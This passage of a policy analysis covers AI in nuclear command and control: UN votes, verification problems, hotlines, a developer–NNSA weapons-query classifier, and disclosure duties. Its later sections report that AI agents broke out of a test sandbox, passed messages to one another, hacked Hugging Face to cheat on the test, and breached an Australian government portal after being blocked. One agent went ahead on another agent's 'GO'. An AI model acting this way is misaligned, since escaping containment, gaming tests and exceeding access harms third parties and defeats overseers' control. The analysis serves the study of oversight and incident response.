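Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate said that separating AI in nuclear weapons from the wider balance between nuclear forces was counterproductive, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such sensitive talks. He called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, which he said would make any commitment speculative and open to varied interpretations.

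The complaint about definitions is fair, but it supports the resolution's third paragraph, which calls for common understandings, more than it supports voting against the resolution. Russia's preference for talks among the nuclear-armed states is more reasonable, since only those states know how their systems work, but such talks would give other countries very little say.

The best-known American objection was to a different resolution, on military AI in general. The US delegation said that resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, although the US had voted for a similar text in 2024. The objection applies poorly to resolution 80/23 because that resolution sets up no body that could control anything.

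The British and French votes are harder to explain, since the preamble approvingly quotes their own pledge of human control. One possible reason is that the resolution's wording is wider than the pledge's. A government that has promised to keep people involved in "critical" actions may not want to promise human control over every part of its command system, much of which has been automatic for decades.

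Japan abstained on the resolution because of the balance between AI's opportunities and its risks, according to TRANSCEND's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. Australia had a similar reservation and wanted more about opportunities, but voted in favour because it thought the text sent a useful "demand signal". Its delegate added that the nuclear-weapon states "are ultimately responsible for managing these risks". Even supporters of international action may therefore see the UN's role as pressing those states to manage the risks.

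RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) calls the resolution a key platform for further dialogue, but there is little sign so far that anyone has used it for that. The subject was due back on the agenda in autumn 2026, but by early December there was no public report of a vote on a follow-up resolution. The First Committee did pass other nuclear texts, including Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, which it approved in October by 150 votes to 7, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

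Another Assembly committee has approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December. North Korea is a co-sponsor. The resolution calls for wider access to AI and opposes a monopoly by a few companies and states, but it explicitly excludes military use.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the P5

The NPT legally obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but it does not regulate how a nuclear-armed state runs its command system. New commitments would have to come from the conferences that review the treaty every few years. These work by consensus, so any party can block an outcome.

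The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Kimball says the five nuclear powers methodically removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently. The final draft was left with a call for "constructive dialogue", which might help with future arms control. The United States claimed it had proposed multilateral talks on strategic stability, covering transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Kimball thinks such a vague offer to five countries with very different forces could lead to more inaction, and would rather the United States start separate talks with Russia and China at once.

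Despite the failure, states made individual promises at the conference. The American and Russian statements on human control both come from reports submitted there. But with an agreed document, the conference could have asked all five to report on AI in the same form, which would have made their answers easier to compare.

The P5 also meet by themselves in the P5 process, which Britain started in 2009 to discuss transparency and the five states' duties under the NPT. The group has no staff and no power over its members. It has produced joint statements and a glossary of nuclear terms, and the glossary might be a sensible place to define human control. The five broadly accept human control of nuclear decisions but have never declared this jointly, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) for the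 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Even five governments might find it difficult to agree on a definition. According to Su and colleagues, China uses the term "nuclear command, control and communications" mainly for software, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. A joint promise of human control over these systems could therefore mean different things to China and the United States.

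Three of the five, China, Russia and the United States, made a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In its four points, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and that Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. If the dialogue takes place, AI in warning systems would be an obvious subject.

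### Bodies that nuclear-armed states can ignore

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in 2021 and binds 75 countries, none of which has nuclear weapons. Its parties held their first review conference in late November and early December 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. Another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty attended, as did 46 observers. The parties warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning could raise the risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control.

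Su and colleagues report that officials from some countries without nuclear weapons have worried, in private meetings, that a promise of human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. This is why the American-led 2023 declaration on military AI lost its sentence on nuclear command. Resolution 80/23 addresses this worry by applying its demands only "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons.

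Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers that stayed away. She cited as evidence a new British inquiry into the veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French law on compensation for test victims. These are real concessions, if the conference caused them, but they concern past tests, and a government can make them without disclosing how its command system works.

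The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are open to a wider group. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The outcome of the Seoul summit included human control of nuclear decisions, but it is not binding. Kimball says the summits have done important work, but he attributes their limited effect to weak support from the United States, Russia and China and to a broad agenda that runs from innovation to autonomous weapons. The Assembly arranged informal exchanges on military AI for 2026 under a separate resolution, which Kimball calls inconclusive.

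Talks on autonomous weapons show how long binding rules can take. Governments began discussing these weapons at the UN in 2014. SIPRI says the expert group agreed on core principles, including that people must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that delegates committed in November 2026 to developing regulations by 2028. It says Russian opposition weakened the agreement. If delegates meet that date, the work will have taken 14 years, on a subject less secret than nuclear command.

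### Why the nuclear inspectors cannot help

The IAEA has inspectors, laboratories and decades of experience, but its job is to stop countries from diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors count and weigh uranium and plutonium, seal containers and review camera footage. They work to thresholds called significant quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. These methods can't be used to check a command system, because it contains no uranium or plutonium.

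The International Atomic Energy Agency's legal powers are weakest in the countries that have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have volunteered only some civil sites for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspections at particular facilities, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009. None of these arrangements covers military command posts.

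Members could amend the agency's statute, but two-thirds of them would have to ratify the change. An amendment adopted in 1999 merely to enlarge the agency's board had still not taken effect 25 years later. A state could instead invite the agency to carry out a special task, as South Africa did in the 1990s so that inspectors could confirm it had dismantled its weapons. But South Africa was giving up its bombs, so it had little left to hide.

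### Counting missiles and checking software

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. Under New START, the United States and Russia declared the number and location of their missiles and bombers, gave each one an identifying number, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Checking a small sample can be enough to expose large-scale cheating. If a state declared 800 launchers and had secretly altered 80 of them, inspectors who examined 18 at random, about 2 per cent of the total, would have an 85 per cent chance of finding at least one altered launcher. The chance that all 18 were unaltered would be about 0.9¹⁸, or 15 per cent.

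Some limits can be checked without inspectors on the ground. Kimball proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze their launchers at current numbers: fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, an estimated 550 for China, and about 96 for Britain and France together. Satellites could do most of the checking. Similarly, the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban treaty can detect explosions anywhere in the world, although the treaty has not entered into force.

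A limit on AI in nuclear command would have none of these advantages. A missile takes up space and needs months to build, whereas a state can copy an AI model in minutes and store it on hardware that looks like any other. In the launcher example, 18 inspections work well because the state cannot repair 80 launchers while the inspectors drive from the airport. In that time it could replace the software on 80 computers, then restore the forbidden version after the inspectors left.

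A launcher counts towards a limit whatever its owner intends to do with it, but a rule on AI would have to cover how a model is used. The same model may be harmless when it sorts maintenance records and dangerous when it ranks a president's options, so inspectors would have to find out what officers use it for. To check human control, inspectors would also need to know how long the officers have to decide and whether they feel free to refuse.

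Cryptography could solve a small part of the problem. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from any file, and changing the file changes the code. A state could give a rival the hash of its approved warning software without revealing the software itself. After an accident, the state could show investigators the file and prove that it was the registered version. But the hash would not prove that the warning computers had been running that file, or that the file was safe.

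Kimball wants a physical gap between warning software and launch authority. Inspectors could check this more easily, perhaps at one site that both sides agree to open, but they would still have to trust that the state had shown them the real site and hadn't connected the two systems afterwards.

Russia opposes even preparatory work on verification unless governments are negotiating a specific agreement. In 2025 Brazil and Norway proposed a UN group of scientists to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. Russia said it would not take part, and that any future talks involving Russia would have to work out the methods from scratch. If Russia keeps this position, experts will have no tested method to offer when negotiators need one.

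### The transparency paradox

A government could in principle reassure other states by opening its system to inspection, but the details it revealed could also help a rival to attack. If it explained how its software distinguishes a missile from a decoy, the rival could build a better decoy. If it showed that its officers need ten minutes to confirm a warning, the rival might look for a faster attack. But if it reveals nothing, the rival may assume that its weapons are set to launch automatically.

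The title of José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender's December 2025 article in *Arms Control Today*, which Kimball cites, describes this kind of problem in nuclear command and control as an "AI-induced transparency paradox". Secrecy about nuclear command is much older than AI, but AI makes the paradox worse. A description of fixed rules gives a rival some clues to the system's weaknesses, but with a copy of an AI model the rival could practise deceiving it. A general description also reassures rivals less than it once did, because even the owner cannot fully predict what the model will do.

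Inspectors have faced a version of this problem with warheads. In the 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on equipment that would measure the contents of a sealed container but show inspectors only a green or red light, keeping the measurements secret. Green would mean that the container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass. This could work because both governments could agree on a mass. Nobody has proposed a comparable quantity for human control, and without one inspectors could learn little from a green light.

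A state can still publish its rules for using AI without revealing the system itself. The rules could state which decisions AI may inform, who must approve each step, and what the crew does when the AI fails. Rivals could exploit little of this information, and they could later compare the rules with the state's behaviour in exercises. This would reassure them only partly, but more than what most nuclear-armed states offer today.

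### Hotlines and advance notice

Confidence-building measures need a partner, but they require much less verification than a treaty because a state can benefit from them even if it distrusts the other side. The best-known is the hotline between Moscow and Washington, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. In 2013 the two countries agreed on another link for cyber incidents. Su and colleagues suggest similar lines for military AI and think one between India and Pakistan could be particularly useful.

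A state that receives a message over a hotline cannot immediately check whether it is true. If a government's AI system accidentally breaks into a rival's warning network, the government will want to say that this was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The message is more believable if the government also makes a sacrifice or takes a visible step, such as shutting down the system, withdrawing forces or handing over technical records that help the victim remove the intruder. States could agree in advance what such a message should contain, since nobody will have time to negotiate this during an incident.

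A military hotline also needs someone to answer it. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts the value of the existing line between the United States and China. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leaders have decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A cyber exchange between automated systems could be over in minutes.

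Advance notice avoids this delay because states send it before anyone is alarmed. A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. In the earlier example, a sensor gives about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. If nine in ten of those alarms came from launches that other countries had announced, crews could set 900 aside, and the chance that an unexplained warning was real would rise from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. That is still very low, but it is a tenfold improvement that requires states only to send a message before each launch.

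Advance notice of a missile or rocket launch has to reach the radar operators. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar operators, and the alarm went as far as President Yeltsin. Software could check each detection against a list of announced launches and show the result on the operator's screen. It should not cancel the warning automatically, because an enemy could announce a test and then launch an attack.

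Another agreement, from 1989, required 14 days' notice of one major exercise with strategic bombers each year. Such notice may matter more as states use AI to watch for preparations for war. A model trained on peacetime activity could easily misclassify a large exercise as a rival preparing for war, so analysts reading its output would need to know that the rival had announced the exercise.

Rules of conduct can also prevent dangerous encounters. Su and colleagues point to a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid provocations such as simulated attacks on each other's ships, and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities near each other's forces. A similar agreement on AI could restrict how autonomous vessels approach submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Compliance with it would be much easier to judge than compliance with a rule about software,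 because crews and sensors can detect how close a vessel comes. But the United States, Britain and Australia have tested AI that helps track Chinese submarines by processing sonar data, and a government that values this advantage may not want to keep its vessels at a distance.

### A Vienna Document for AI

The Vienna Document shows how several such measures could work together. European and North American governments first adopted it in 1990, and it now applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It is politically but not legally binding. Each member sends the others a yearly account of its armed forces, gives 42 days' notice of exercises above certain sizes, such as 9,000 troops, and accepts a small number of inspections. If a member sees unusual military activity by another member, it can ask for an explanation, and the other state should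 reply within 48 hours.

An AI instrument on this model could require each nuclear-armed state to:

- report once a year which functions in nuclear warning, planning and communications use AI, and which of them can act without a person's approval
- announce when a new kind of AI system is about to enter service in any of these functions
- warn others before an exercise in which AI systems operate near their nuclear forces
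- answer questions about unusual activity within a fixed time, much shorter than 48 hours in a crisis
- allow visits to confirm a physical gap between warning and launch systems

The yearly report would be the most useful item, and would reveal little that an enemy could exploit, but it would be hard to decide what belongs in it. Under the Vienna Document, states count soldiers and tanks, whereas they could argue about whether a piece of software is AI. They could avoid some of this argument by reporting software according to its function, including anything that changes what a person sees when assessing an attack, whether or not it learns from data. This rule would cover both the old Soviet Perimeter system and the newest model.

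The OSCE could not run the instrument itself, because China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not members. The Vienna Document also has a poor recent record. In February 2022, Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering on its border, and Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours. The procedure could not stop the invasion, and an AI instrument could not stop a state that had decided to attack either. But Russia's silence was informative, because a state that needs reassurance learns something when its rival refuses to give any, even if it cannot verify any of the figures in a yearly report.

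### The US–China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on their first official channel for AI incidents. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a follow-up exchange in November.

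It is unclear whether this exchange took place. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue with China", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week was supposed to advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the newspaper's account of the results describes only the leaders' understanding that people should be involved in military decisions, and mentions no separate session. Another opportunity comes in December, when Trump and Xi are expected to meet at the G20 summit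 in Miami.

The channel is also still vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. Bessent, the official who has described it most fully, runs the US Treasury. His department would be a sensible place to receive a warning that an AI system had damaged a bank, but a warning about damage to a missile-warning network would have to reach military commanders within minutes. The AI channel therefore needs a direct connection to the military crisis line. The two governments could test the channel by sending a message at three in the morning and timing the reply.

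Experts from the two countries have made more specific proposals. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who belong to an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, published recommendations in September that The Straits Times summarises. Sisson wants to let only people start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term for different levels of automation. He also proposes a military hotline so that either side can say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

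These red lines address the danger that an autonomous system exceeds its instructions and the victim mistakes this for a deliberate attack. But a rule about who starts a cyberattack is nearly impossible for the victim to check. Officers who find malicious software in their warning system cannot tell whether a person approved it, and may have to assume the worst either way. Sisson's rule would also still allow a person to order such an attack.

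A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command systems would be simpler, because the victim would have to establish only where the attack came from, and not whether a person or a machine was responsible. Even tracing the source is hard. The military obstacle is that both countries may want to keep cyberattack as an option, and American plans to stop missiles before launch ("left of launch") include it. An attack on a conventional command system might also reach the nuclear one by accident if their networks are entangled. A ban would therefore work best if each side also told the other, in general terms, which systems to leave alone.

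Neither China nor the United States has endorsed the proposals. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to the department that handles nuclear arms control, so that department is the obvious one to consider them. In the United States, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both value AI in their competition with each other.

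### Small steps or a treaty

Su and colleagues recommend starting with measures that rival states might accept now. They consider a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic, because trust is low and countries differ widely in their technology. They would use existing summits and small groups of states to compare risks, then move on to hotlines, published national policies and shared safety standards. They also think states could soon agree to ban autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which apparently nobody has yet put into service. The ban might have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states could not avoid it by relabelling them. A UN expert group might come later.

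Kimball accepts coordinated commitments as a start but wants enforceable prohibitions, and recent events partly support his view. Two years after Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear decisions, their governments had progressed no further than a channel with no publicly known staff. Small steps can also replace larger ones if governments respond to calls for limits by pointing to an existing dialogue.

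The Cold War offers a better precedent for the gradual approach. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests within two months, and agreed to the first limits on long-range missiles within nine years. The hotline did not delay these treaties, and both governments could use it while they negotiated. It did not cause them either, and fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably did more to bring them about.

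The case for the gradual approach would be stronger if a warning about a real incident passed through the US–China channel and led both sides to change their behaviour, or if several nuclear-armed states responded to resolution 80/23 by publishing what AI does in their command systems, in enough detail for others to compare. The case for a treaty would be much stronger if a message sent through the channel went unanswered in the first serious incident, or if governments kept narrowing their promises. A reliable way to inspect the gap between warning and launch systems without exposing either would also help the case for a treaty by removing the main technical objection, as would a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in 2028 that included the major military powers.

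For now, the case for small steps is stronger, mainly because no nuclear-armed state appears ready to sign anything more demanding. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an analysis from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the limits of the UN's efforts to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. A treaty would face all three obstacles. But scientists can test inspection methods on mock command posts, and diplomats can draft definitions, before any state is willing to sign. This would shorten the delay if a close call made governments want an agreement quickly.

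## Weapons knowledge and AI agents outside military control

Treaties and hotlines mostly deal with AI that governments operate. But a member of the public could ask a chatbot for help making a nuclear weapon, and an AI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks with little supervision) could break into a government network while looking something up. No military command oversees how people use these products, so the developer has to act first and may be the only party that knows something has gone wrong.

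### Screening questions about weapons

A developer can test its model on most dangerous subjects by asking for something harmful and judging the answer, but it cannot do this properly for nuclear weapons because the most important details are classified. A tester who has never seen them cannot tell an answer that would work from one that only sounds right. The US government also interprets the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as making weapon designs secret even when a private citizen works them out, so a company that found a correct answer might not be allowed to keep it.

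The government has the opposite problem. The NNSA, which produces American warheads, employs people who know the answers, but it does not run a public chatbot and cannot see what users ask.

In April 2024 the NNSA and Anthropic began assessing the Claude models together. NNSA staff spent a year probing the models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

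The NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy, so neither could show the other real examples. Anthropic instead used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, a figure given in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

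The test was small, with only about 80 harmless prompts, judging by the percentages. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 80 attempts could still have a false alarm rate of up to 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. As with missile warnings, even a much lower rate would matter if real cases are rare. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is a real attempt to develop a weapon, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Only about one flag in a hundred would then be real. But a company can take days to review a flag, and a mistaken one wastes little more than the reviewer's time.

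Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. It wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately suspicious prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic published no detection rate for real traffic. Such a rate would be hard to calculate without knowing how many attempts the classifier had missed.

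The NNSA was examining a product that it might also use. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partners were also looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret environments. This made the work vulnerable when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026 and the NNSA issued stop-work orders to the company. If those orders covered the screening, a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons interrupted a safeguard that both sides wanted. Anthropic's account of a later partnership with the Energy Department already lists the classifier among past projects. A list of indicators needs regular revision, because models learn more and users find new ways to ask.

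Even so, the NNSA and Anthropic's work is a good example of how a state and a developer can divide responsibility. The NNSA wrote the criteria and checked the results, while Anthropic built the tool and monitored the traffic, and neither could have done the other's part.

### What published weights leave uncovered

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with the NNSA if they chose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and draws on tests of the model, outside experts and monitoring after release. OpenAI (2026) says the framework explains how its practices fit new Californian and European rules. But outside experts without a clearance are no better placed than OpenAI's own staff to judge an answer about weapon design. The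 US government's existing testing agreements with developers focus on other dangers and do not obviously fill this gap.

A classifier works only while users' messages pass through the developer's computers, so it can't screen messages to a model with published weights that users run on their own computers. Users can also retrain such a model to stop refusing requests. Meier (2024), writing on AI and weapons of mass destruction, predicted that the limits companies set would not remain fully effective, and that the spread of models might become a bigger problem than misuse of existing ones.

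Meier also points out that making the nuclear material for a bomb is still expensive and takes large industrial facilities. A terrorist group with an unrestricted model would therefore still lack plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A government with a nuclear industry could gain more, since AI can help optimise the production of both materials, but it also has physicists and so needs a chatbot less. The main barrier to a new nuclear arsenal is still control of the material, which is the job of states and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, though screening by developers is a useful second barrier.

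The last good opportunity to test an open-weight model is before its publication. Government weapons experts would have to examine a version with its refusals removed, since some users will remove them. The NNSA could offer this testing to American companies, but Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI are unlikely to bring an unreleased model to the agency that makes American warheads. China's own weapons experts could test those models.

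A developer in a country without nuclear weapons has no such experts to consult. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the recognised nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons, so they would have to be careful about sharing a list of indicators abroad. Even telling a company only that its model has failed could reveal sensitive information, because it confirms that some of the model's answers are correct.

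### The agents that left their test

The OpenAI incident that Gryazin cites began in July 2026, when OpenAI gave several models a set of 898 tasks to test the limits of their hacking ability. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal service to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

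The agents discussed 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, which made up 93 per cent of all the tasks they discussed. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they believed the test would also check their method. It did not, so days of hacking gained them nothing. A government that found a similar intruder in a military network would ask what its sponsor wanted, and might mistake an attempt to pass a test for a hostile plan.

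Gryazin rightly does not infer from this that a language model could break into nuclear command. Hugging Face runs an internet platform that accepts files from the public, whereas the most sensitive nuclear networks have no internet connection, and much of the American equipment is old and specialised. The agents also lacked the protections that OpenAI gives its public products. In later tests, the company found that the normal ChatGPT setup could make the same kind of attack more than a hundred times less likely.

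But the way the isolation failed is relevant to nuclear networks. OpenAI had tested the barrier, and the agents got past it through a connection that engineers had opened so the models could install software. Nuclear networks also need software updates, maintenance and sensor data. A fail-safe review should therefore examine every permitted connection and not assume that the absence of an internet link is sufficient. Networks around the nuclear forces, such as those of contractors and conventional commands, are easier to reach, and an intrusion there could cause alarm if they are entangled with nuclear ones.

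The agents' written reasoning also shows that a model's own restraint can be weak. Some agents wrote that the hacking was wrong and took no further part. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A military system that requires an agent to ask permission therefore has to verify that the approval came from a person authorised to give it.

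OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI already used monitors that read the models' reasoning elsewhere in the company, but did not run them on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, containment depended partly on using a tool the company already had.

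Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it to the company's own test. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. If the victim had been a nuclear-armed state, it would have had at least five days in which it could have mistakenly blamed a rival.

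### Eighty-four days

An earlier intrusion had by then gone unnoticed for a month. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. When an Australian government website blocked its access to some of the information, the agent got around the restriction and into the infrastructure behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal. The dates below come mostly from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but most other accounts give June.

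| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 89 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 96 |

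The direct harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics rather than patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". But KBIA reports that the government was not sure what the agent had done until the technical briefing, 12 days after the email.

OpenAI took 84 days to report the agent in a health statistics portal: 54 to notice it and 30 more to report it. That is about 6,000 times the 20 minutes a US president might have to decide whether to launch on warning. The two cases are not quite comparable, because the agent in the portal was not an emergency. If OpenAI had discovered an agent inside a missile-warning network, it would surely have telephoned someone that day. The delay in noticing the agent is therefore more worrying than the delay in reporting it, because even in an emergency OpenAI could not have raised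 the alarm until it noticed the agent.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is a great improvement on 54 days, but a missile can reach its target in that time.

The company's timetable for telling the public is much slower. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but sets no deadline for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have counted as complex, a category meant particularly for cases involving third parties. OpenAI could warn a victim privately long before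 it published anything, but a foreign government would depend on the company's judgement.

OpenAI's judgement about what to disclose has been questionable. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German wiki site. The company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune. OpenAI said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the reporting deadlines in a European code of practice did not clearly cover the case.

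Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also all reported incidents months late, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report incidents, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so. Australia now plans to create one. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider requiring reports within a fixed time.

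The Australian government also performed poorly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that its systems had failed to detect the breach. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a statement about the attack on Hugging Face, unaware that an agent from the same company had entered a government portal 36 days earlier. Albanese complained that OpenAI had only emailed a public mailbox. This was a fair criticism of such a large company, but researchers normally use that mailbox to report security flaws, and Services Australia took five days to pass the message to the country's cyber experts.

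### Who should be told, and how fast

Developers' first responsibility to other countries is to keep AI agents contained during testing, because an agent that stays inside its test environment causes no incident abroad that they would have to explain. This means monitoring internal tests at least as closely as public products, and giving someone on duty the authority to stop a test.

Developers also owe prompt notice when containment fails. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30 days between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". A company could avoid most of this delay by sending two notices. In the first, sent within hours, it would say only that one of its agents may have entered a particular network, when this happened and whether the agent is still running. In the second, it would give the confirmed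 facts. Some early notices would be wrong and waste officials' time, but a government that has just found an unexplained intruder would much rather have a provisional explanation than none.

A developer can also provide the agent's instructions and written reasoning, which an accused government usually cannot. OpenAI published extracts from its agents' reasoning and messages, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour independently. A suspicious government might still think the records were forged, and in a crisis nobody would have weeks to check them. But records that officials can compare with traces on their own network are more persuasive than a denial alone.

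Each nuclear-armed state should publish a contact whom AI developers can alert. The contact should be available at all hours, able to confirm who is calling and able to reach military commanders directly. Without a check on the caller's identity, an attacker could pose as an AI company and explain away a real intrusion.

Warning a rival state is harder. An American company may be reluctant to call the Russian military, and Russian officers may not believe the warning. The US government could pass warnings to rivals through official lines, such as the new US–China channel for AI incidents. But it might hesitate if the agent had exposed a weakness in a rival's network that US intelligence agencies would like to use. The developer should therefore also contact the affected state directly, even if its message is taken less seriously than a government's.

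States must also harden their networks, but ordinary advice on this does not always suit nuclear systems. The Australian Signals Directorate advises government and critical infrastructure organisations to accept occasional brief outages of internet-facing services so that staff can fix flaws quickly. Engineers can take a missile-warning system offline for repairs only if a second system keeps working.

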